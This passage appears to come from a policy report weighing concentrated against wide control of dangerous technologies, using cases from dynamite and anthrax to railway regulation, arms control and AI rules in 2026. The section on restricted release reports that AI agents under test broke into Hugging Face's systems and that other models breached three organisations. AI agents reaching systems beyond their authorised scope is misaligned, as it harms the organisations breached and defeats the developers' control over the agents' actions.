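If five holders each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. With 1,000 holders and a 0.01 per cent chance each, it is 9.5 per cent. Wide access is about twice as risky in this example, even though each holder is a hundred times less likely to fail. If each of the 1,000 holders had a 1 per cent chance of failure, at least one failure would be almost certain.

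The ranking changes if failures differ in size. In the table, a failure at one of the five large holders kills 1,000 people, and a failure at one of the small holders kills 100.

| | Five holders | 1,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each fails in a year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.05 | 0.1 |
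| Average deaths a year | 50 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure, if all holders fail together | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if all holders fail together | 5,000 | 100,000 |

The last two rows assume that all the holders rely on the same safety equipment and fail only when it does. Years with any failure become much rarer, especially with 1,000 holders, but when a failure happens, every holder fails at once. The average number of deaths stays the same. A government that could cope with a few hundred casualties at a time might still prefer independent failures to a small chance of 100,000 deaths.

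These figures are invented, and real ones are scarce because organisations rarely publish their accidents and near misses. An argument for concentrated control is therefore incomplete if it rests only on the number of holders.

### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and it soon became essential to mining and construction. Within two decades, Russian revolutionaries and Irish nationalists were using it in bombs. The Pell Center's *November 11, 2019* (2019), which introduces an interview with the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, describes dynamite as the first modern terrorists' weapon of choice.

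Cronin argues in *Power to the People* that new patterns of political violence have long emerged when ordinary people gained access to destructive inventions. She expects digital technology to have a similar effect, because it gives many people means of violence that only states used to have. In *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of her book, Hammes (2020) observes that analysts of terrorists' use of modern technology often point to high-profile events. Cronin is concerned with technologies that become cheap and common, which a government cannot control by guarding a few arsenals.

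Dynamite is good evidence that wide access can change who commits violence, but weaker evidence that access alone causes terrorism, because people remember dynamite partly for the bombings. Petrol is also cheap, common and deadly, yet few political movements have made it their main weapon. A stick of dynamite can kill only the people near it. In the table's terms, dynamite had a huge number of holders and a low toll per failure, so governments could accept some misuse in return for tunnels and mines. After the Irish bombings of the early 1880s, Britain kept dynamite legal but in 1883 made it a crime to possess explosives in suspicious circumstances.

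### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, pieced the events together from interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes and a list that the Russian government used to compensate families. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. They knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and used this to work out where each had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres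 long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city.

Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. From then until the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. Sheep and cattle also died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat would not explain why people and animals fell ill along the path of the wind, so this is strong evidence that the spores came from the laboratory.

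Secrecy probably increased the death toll. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. On 11 April, nine days after the release, doctors confirmed that the disease was anthrax, and the authorities then put up posters warning people about uninspected meat. Some victims did not fall ill until May, so an immediate warning would have given doctors time to treat them with antibiotics before symptoms appeared.

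The public waited much longer for an explanation, until May 1992, when a newspaper quoted Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak. A private company or a university would have found it much harder to hide 66 deaths for 13 years, because it could not have seized the hospital records.

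### Insiders and leaked tools

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a medical researcher for the US Army, had acted alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, he died in an apparent suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

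The National Academies' review, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), agreed with the FBI about the strain of anthrax but found that scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' source. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the reviewers also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the skills to prepare the spores. They did not consider whether he was guilty. If the Justice Department was right, the attacker was one of the few people the government trusted to work with anthrax, and limiting access to trusted people did not prevent the attack.

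Computer code is easier to steal than spores. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had reportedly known about for years. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. In June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and cost the shipping firm Maersk up to $300 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

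Both attacks were failures with a shared cause, because so many organisations ran the same software with the same flaw. They also show two dangers of concentrated control. While the agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft, the computers running the software remained vulnerable, and the theft then gave other governments a tool they had not had to develop.

These cases are famous because control failed, so they cannot show how often trusted holders fail. Many laboratories have handled dangerous bacteria without a known release, but Sverdlovsk shows that a government can hide an accident for years.

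### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats belonged to hundreds of small owners, and no government decided who could run one. A steamboat boiler first killed people in 1816. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate from the historian Louis Hunter that explosions had killed 3,270 people in the United States by 1848. Congress did not pass a safety law until 1838, and it had no measurable effect. An effective law followed in 1852, 36 years after the first deaths.

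Part of the delay came from ignorance. Many engineers believed that a boiler exploded only when the pressure rose suddenly, or that water inside it turned into explosive hydrogen. After an explosion killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. The researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and found that a gradual rise in pressure was just as deadly, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Steamboat owners had refused to help earlier investigators, and many politicians thought that safety was none of the government's business. Congress acted only after the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people.

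The U.S. steamboat law of 1838 required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Inspectors collected their fees from the owners of the boats they inspected and had almost no power to stop a dangerous boat from sailing. The 1852 law paid inspectors from public funds and made them test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. The law barred a passenger steamboat from getting its licence until it complied with these rules.

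Langlois and colleagues estimated how many miles passengers and crew travelled on western rivers each year, so they could separate the danger of a journey from the growth of traffic. The table averages their yearly rates.

| Per billion person-miles | 1825–29 | 1847–51 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 44 | 9 | 2 |
| Deaths | 238 | 105 | 28 |

Steamboat travel became much safer before an effective law passed. Builders gradually improved boilers, and around 1850 many boats got a pump that kept the boiler full of water at the dock, where most explosions happened. But a technology can kill more people each year even as each use becomes safer. Steamboat traffic grew about 36-fold between 1825 and 1851, so explosions still killed about 250 people in 1850.

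The researchers estimated that the rate of explosions after the 1852 law was about 65 per cent lower than the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were would predict. The new pumps and gauges might explain some of the fall, because they spread at about the same time and the study has no comparison group of rivers without the law. However, the researchers found no significant drop when they tested 1848 or 1850 as the starting date, which makes the law a more likely cause.

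Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its regulations, but their own account gives reasons to doubt this. Only 500 copies of the Franklin Institute's report were printed separately, and steamboat crews knew little about it until the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of a new report in 1849. Most of the fall in explosions had happened by then.

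The 1852 law made steamboats safer without limiting ownership to a few companies. It worked because inspectors could test a boiler before it failed, and could bar an owner from carrying passengers if he did not comply. But Congress had decades to get the rules right because each explosion killed at most a few hundred people. A government can't wait for repeated accidents with a technology if the first one might kill millions.

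### When does investment favour the defender?

Wide access gives a technology to people who want to protect themselves as well as to people who want to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined what happens when both sides invest more. One of their models concerns flaws in software that an attacker can exploit only if the defender has not found them. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, then:

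flaws that only the attacker knows = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a program has ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker will on average have 2 × 8 ÷ 10 = 1.6 flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds five, the attacker will have 2.5. If each finds eight, the number falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but help defenders once the tools can find nearly all of them.

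Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for an army defending a border. An invader can attack a gap in the line with all its forces until the defending army is large enough to cover the whole border. In 1940, for example, Germany avoided France's main fortifications by invading through Belgium, where the French had not extended them.

Missile defence is probably an exception. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success. On average, two missiles would hit the ship in an attack of ten, and 20 would in an attack of 100. Extra interceptors cannot form a complete barrier around the ship, because they would get in each other's way.

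The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. The second assumption failed in the attacks of 2017, when Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in Windows but many customers had not updated their computers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that the advantage to defenders depends on companies investing in security. A large cloud company might use AI to find and fix its flaws within days, while a small hospital runs old software for years. The same tools could then make the cloud company safer and the hospital less safe.

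Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Biology may be closer to missile defence than to software, because scientists cannot patch the human body, and vaccines take time to develop, test and manufacture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. A defender with the best technology may therefore be unable to protect people from a less advanced attacker.

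### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

AI models score better than experts on some written tests of biology, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

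Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it.

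So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

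The trial is the best direct evidence on this question because it measured what people did in a laboratory, and random assignment made the groups comparable. It makes a large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners unlikely, but does not rule out a large effect on trained biologists, who may know which questions to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Developers have also released much more capable models since. Even a modest effect can matter when many people have access. If all the risk from the 1,000 holders in the earlier example came from misuse, and AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would rise from 9.5 to 13.1 per cent.

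### Restricted and open release of AI models

Developers have started to limit access to the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety rules. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access over time.

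Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives a reason for this approach. If the testers use Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar, defenders find more flaws while attackers find the same number as before. In the example of the program with ten flaws, suppose each side would find five with ordinary tools. If Astra helps the defenders find eight, the number known only to attackers falls from 2.5 to 1. Companies without access to Astra can benefit only from fixes to software that companies with access also use.

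Restricting access to customers does not protect the public from the developer's own mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered its agents' likely role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

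The attacks of 2017 are the best historical evidence for restricted release. Criminals and governments had the same chance as defenders to study the leaked tool, and they caused serious damage within weeks even though a fix already existed. Similarly, a developer cannot recall an open-weight model if someone later discovers a dangerous use. The case for restricted release is strongest in biology, where defenders may have no quick way to use the same model to protect people.

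Supporters of open release can point to the years before the leak, when the flaw stayed in Windows because the people who knew about it kept it secret. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code tends to help defenders more than hackers, because hackers are likely to find the flaws anyway and publication prompts more programmers to fix them. Swire contrasts code with military secrets such as the location of land mines, where an army has little to learn from outsiders and publication mainly helps the enemy.

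Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for flaws and hidden behaviour without the developer's permission, much as programmers examine published code. But if they find that the model helps people make weapons, they cannot fix copies that others have already downloaded. Open release also gives small companies and poorer countries tools they could not build themselves, including tools for defence. The biology trial supports releasing models like those of mid-2025, because restricting them would have hindered legitimate users somewhat and prevented little misuse by beginners.

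The evidence supports different rules for different abilities. For software flaws, a developer can give defenders a head start and then widen access as they install the fixes, although the slowest organisations will need help to keep up. For biology, a delay is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare vaccines, treatments and ways to detect an outbreak early. In both cases, independent inspectors would need access to the developer's tests, because customers and the public cannot see failures before release.

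## When has concentrated control been broken up or restrained?

Outside inspectors can examine an AI developer's tests only if the developer agrees or someone with authority over it requires it to allow them. American governments gained such authority over railways, power companies and the telephone company AT&T only after years of complaints, and usually a court ruling or a scandal too. Countries find it harder to restrain one another because no higher authority can make them comply.

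### Railway rates

In the 1870s many farmers in the American Midwest could reach distant markets by only one railway. The Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867, campaigned against high and uneven rates, with support from merchants in towns that paid more than neighbouring towns. Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the "Granger laws", which capped rates or set up commissions to do so. The railways argued in court that a state could not set a private company's prices. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses, the Supreme Court ruled that states could set prices for businesses on which the public depended.

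Several states weakened or repealed their laws within a few years, after railways resisted them and investment fell sharply in the depression that began in 1873. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Wabash v. Illinois*, that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders. The Wabash railway had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. After the ruling, only Congress could stop this kind of pricing on interstate routes. It passed the Interstate Commerce Act less than four months later. It could act quickly because both houses had already passed competing bills.

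The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable rates and banned secret rebates like those Standard Oil had received. It also created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to hear complaints. But in 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC could declare a rate unreasonable but not set a new one, so a railway that lost a case could lower its rate slightly and wait for the next complaint. Congress did not give the commission power to set maximum rates until 1906, which was 35 years after the first Granger laws. Average freight rates were already falling before 1887, so their continued fall for much of this period is not evidence that the early commission worked.

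### Did the railways capture their regulator?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railways themselves wanted federal regulation. Price wars were ruining them, their private agreements to share traffic kept breaking down, and one federal commission was less trouble than many state ones. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. The economist George Stigler generalized the argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), claiming that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

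The early history does not fit this theory well. The 1887 act banned the traffic-sharing agreements that many railways had hoped to make enforceable. After 1906 the commission refused the railways' requests for rate increases, and Albro Martin argues in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that these refusals starved them of investment. *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, by Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast (1989), takes a middle position, describing the 1887 act as a bargain that helped railways and short-distance shippers at the expense of long-distance shippers.

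Stigler's theory fits the later ICC better. In 1935 Congress put road haulage under the commission, which then limited the number of new trucking firms, protecting both the railways and the existing hauliers. Congress removed most of these controls in 1980 and abolished the ICC in 1995. The ICC was at first too weak to restrain the railways, then strict with them, and later shielded them from competitors. An industry's control over its regulator can therefore change over time.

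### Electricity holding companies and public power

By the 1920s most states had commissions that set electricity prices, but the holding companies that owned the local suppliers operated across many states, so no single commission could regulate them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating them in 1928. Over seven years it collected evidence that holding companies overcharged their own local suppliers for management and construction, and customers paid the cost. The collapse of Samuel Insull's holding companies in 1932 ruined many small investors and gave Congress a reason to act.

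The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 confined most holding companies to a single connected system and allowed no more than two layers of them above a local supplier. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also had to approve their borrowing. With two layers, someone could still have controlled the $100 million in power companies from the earlier example with about $1.6 million, compared with $400,000 if a third layer had been allowed. Confining holding companies to one system therefore did more to reduce the size of these groups than limiting the number of layers.

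The industry sent Congress a flood of telegrams opposing the bill, and a Senate investigation found that lobbyists had signed some of them with names from a city directory. The Supreme Court upheld the power to break up holding companies in 1946. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Most households still had only one supplier, but fewer people controlled suppliers in many states. Congress repealed the law in 2005.

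The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, restrained private power companies by competing with them. The government already owned a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, which it had begun during the First World War to power nitrate plants for explosives. Senator George Norris campaigned through the 1920s for the government to sell the dam's electricity to the public, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover vetoed his bills. Franklin Roosevelt created the TVA in 1933. It sold cheap power to towns and cooperatives, and Roosevelt presented its prices as a yardstick for judging what private companies charged. The companies objected, with some justification, that the TVA had cheap federal capital and did not pay ordinary taxes. In 1939 Tennessee's main private supplier sold its system to the TVA and local governments for $78.6 million.

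In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti (2014) found that manufacturing in the Tennessee Valley kept growing faster than in comparable places even after federal subsidies declined. They estimated that other regions lost as much as the valley gained from firms clustering there, so the country benefited only from the infrastructure. The TVA also became a monopoly supplier, which means public ownership transferred control without dispersing it. Its reservoirs forced thousands of families to move.

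### AT&T's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which controlled 98 per cent of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85 per cent of local ones. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made over 90 per cent of telecommunications equipment and sold it to AT&T's operating companies. The department wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing firms.

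The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered AT&T vital to national defence. In 1956 the parties settled with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. AT&T remained whole, but it had to stay out of other industries and license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents made up 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because the company's research arm, Bell Labs, had worked on military technology and basic science.

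*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used the decree to measure whether Bell's patents had been holding back other inventors. It counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's, with closely matched patents from other owners as a comparison group, as described in the published version of 2020. Citations rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000, in the first five years. The increase was 32 per cent among young and small companies and individual inventors, compared with about 6 per cent among large, old companies, which could probably have negotiated a licence anyway.

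The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the increase in citations at 7 per cent. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, as the dispute over electrical patents showed.

The decree failed to achieve the lawsuit's purpose, which was to help competitors in telecommunications. AT&T's operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, according to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone, but buyers could not have connected it to AT&T's network. The government sued again in 1974 and broke up AT&T in 1984, 35 years after the first suit.

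An AI start-up could be in a similar position if it could use a leading model for free but had to rent computing power from a company that sold a competing product. Compulsory licensing might also discourage research by AI developers more than it did at AT&T, because AI developers have no guaranteed return on their investment. After compulsory licensing, Bell Labs produced only slightly fewer inventions that built on its own patents, which Watzinger and colleagues attribute to regulation that guaranteed AT&T a return.

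### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to restrain the other's use of nuclear energy, and no court or legislature could impose a settlement on them. The first detailed American plan came in March from a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They believed that inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

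Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman appointed as negotiator, made the plan harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his changes, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only later (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue.

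In December 1946 ten countries on the United Nations' atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several causes could have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials saw little reason to compromise because they thought he would need a long time to build one. Even with goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them much of what the Soviet Union wanted to hide from a possible enemy.

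They think better diplomacy would probably not have changed the result, and the conditions they think might have changed it were unlikely, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. There is less evidence about Soviet motives than about American ones, but Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The world had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

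### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, succeeded partly because it required much less of the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline.

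The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave both superpowers reasons to stop more countries getting the bomb, and the superpowers pressed others to join the effort. Weaker states also had something to gain. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), West German officials feared in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the inspections would also let Moscow see that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

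Most countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before it joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and all have nuclear weapons, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. The treaty restrained the spread of nuclear weapons by writing the existing concentration of power into international law. An AI treaty on the same terms would let a few countries keep the most powerful systems, and all other countries would have to trust them.

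### Encryption export controls

The American government gave up power it held through its controls on encryption. Until the 1970s almost nobody outside governments needed strong encryption. Then computers spread through business, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would lose access to them. It tried to stop public funding for the research, and the organisers of one conference received a warning that their meeting would break arms export rules.

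In 1979 the agency began to discuss the problem openly with universities, and Vermeer credits these talks with a temporary consensus that some review was legitimate. But through the 1980s and early 1990s the government still treated encryption as a munition, and companies generally could not export strong products unless the authorities could obtain a key. The usual limit was a 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using idle time on ordinary office computers.

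By then banks and online shops needed encryption too, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits. In 1996 a report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Courts began to treat computer code as speech, which the American constitution protects. By 2000, about two decades after the first disputes, the government had removed most of the controls.

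The government retreated too late to prevent some of the damage. Programmers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and Vermeer notes that researchers were still finding related flaws in emergency services' radios in 2023. The government also kept trying to read encrypted messages. It had lost control of the product, but it could still look for other ways to read them, including weaknesses in the standards.

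Software firms had an advantage over the farmers of the 1870s because the export controls on strong encryption were already failing. Foreign customers could buy it elsewhere, so the controls hurt the economy without keeping it from the people the government most worried about.

### Why some weapons are easier to limit

To find out whether the technology itself affects the chances of an agreement, Vaynman and Volpe examined every type of weapon or weapon platform that modern states have used, 24 technologies in all. Five of them changed enough over time to count twice, which gives 29 episodes. For each, the researchers looked at whether states signed an arms control agreement, what it covered and how they checked compliance. They rated the technologies on two measures:

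- **Distinguishability:** how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The rating depends on whether the two look different, follow different routes of development and appear in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other.
- **Integration:** how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The rating depends on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, with separate scores for the military and civilian sides.

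If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need to get closer to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspection may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones could also learn how its commercial drones work and how much equipment the country could produce in a war. When both are true, an inspection close enough to be useful is too intrusive to accept.

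| Group | Easy to tell apart? | Widely used? | Examples | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | Yes | No | Long-range rockets after 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 of 16 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | Nuclear and chemical technology | 3 of 6 |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | Cyber weapons, modern drones | 1 of 5 |

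Victors imposed three of the 16 agreements in the second row on defeated countries. Most of the others relied on spying or limited where and when inspectors could go. In 1922, for instance, the great naval powers agreed to limit their battleships without inspections, since heavy guns and armour made a battleship hard to pass off as a merchant ship. The one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspection system.

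The best evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet space rockets, and the Soviets refused American demands for inspections. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and still stood on open launch pads. The two sides then reached a deal without inspections.

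Agreement on limiting space weapons became harder to reach over time. In 1967, when satellites had few uses and their purposes were easy to identify, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

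The difference between the technologies is a good explanation for the different outcomes. Relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, which could explain both results. But in June 1979 the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck on how to tell a weapon from a civilian spacecraft.

The ratings are less convincing. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same scores: hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces and widely used in the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons, which have a strong inspection system, in the more hopeful group and biological weapons in the dead zone. Both placements fit the theory, but a researcher who did not know the outcomes might have put the two together. The dead zone has only five episodes, so moving even one affects how well the evidence supports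 the theory.

An agreement can also fail to restrain the countries that sign it. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention by 1975, but in 1979 anthrax escaped from its military laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Military and civilian systems can run on similar code, so an inspector would need to see how a system works inside. A government would fear that this could expose the many other weapons and products that use the same methods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries agree to limit how they use AI rather than what they build. They acknowledge that other countries would then learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

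This is a forecast, and AI is not one of the study's 29 episodes. It might not qualify, because the study excludes electricity and other technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves. The researchers excluded them partly because countries had little reason to limit them. If AI proves dangerous enough, governments may have stronger reasons to cooperate than they had over electricity, though the inspection problem would remain.

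*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the same two measures to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey agrees that these models are widely used and hard to classify as civilian or military. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help army medics decide whom to treat first, and one that answers customers' questions could sort intelligence reports. But he argues that the difficulty varies with the stage of development. He considers computing power the most promising of a model's inputs for telling civilian from military use, though the same computers can simulate the climate or a war. He also proposes limits on particular weapons that use AI.

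A narrow, weak limit of this kind already exists. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying, but each has its own reason to keep the agreement because a mistaken launch would be a disaster for both.

### Rules for AI in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over AI developers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order companies to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has postponed the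 act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

US states have regulated AI before Congress, as they did with railways. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws make information public, but they don't regulate prices, ownership or which customers a company must serve. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A ruling against the states could push Congress to act, as the *Wabash* decision did, but only if enough members already agree on what to do. Developers may prefer a single weak federal law to many state ones, for the reasons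 Kolko attributed to the railways.

The federal government has relied mainly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. No court can enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the steamboat inspectors of 1838, who collected their fees from the owners.

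The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports that the investigation concerns safety. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which the drafters of a voluntary accord cannot do. Its earlier investigation of electricity holding companies led to no law for seven years, but it supplied much of the evidence Congress eventually used.

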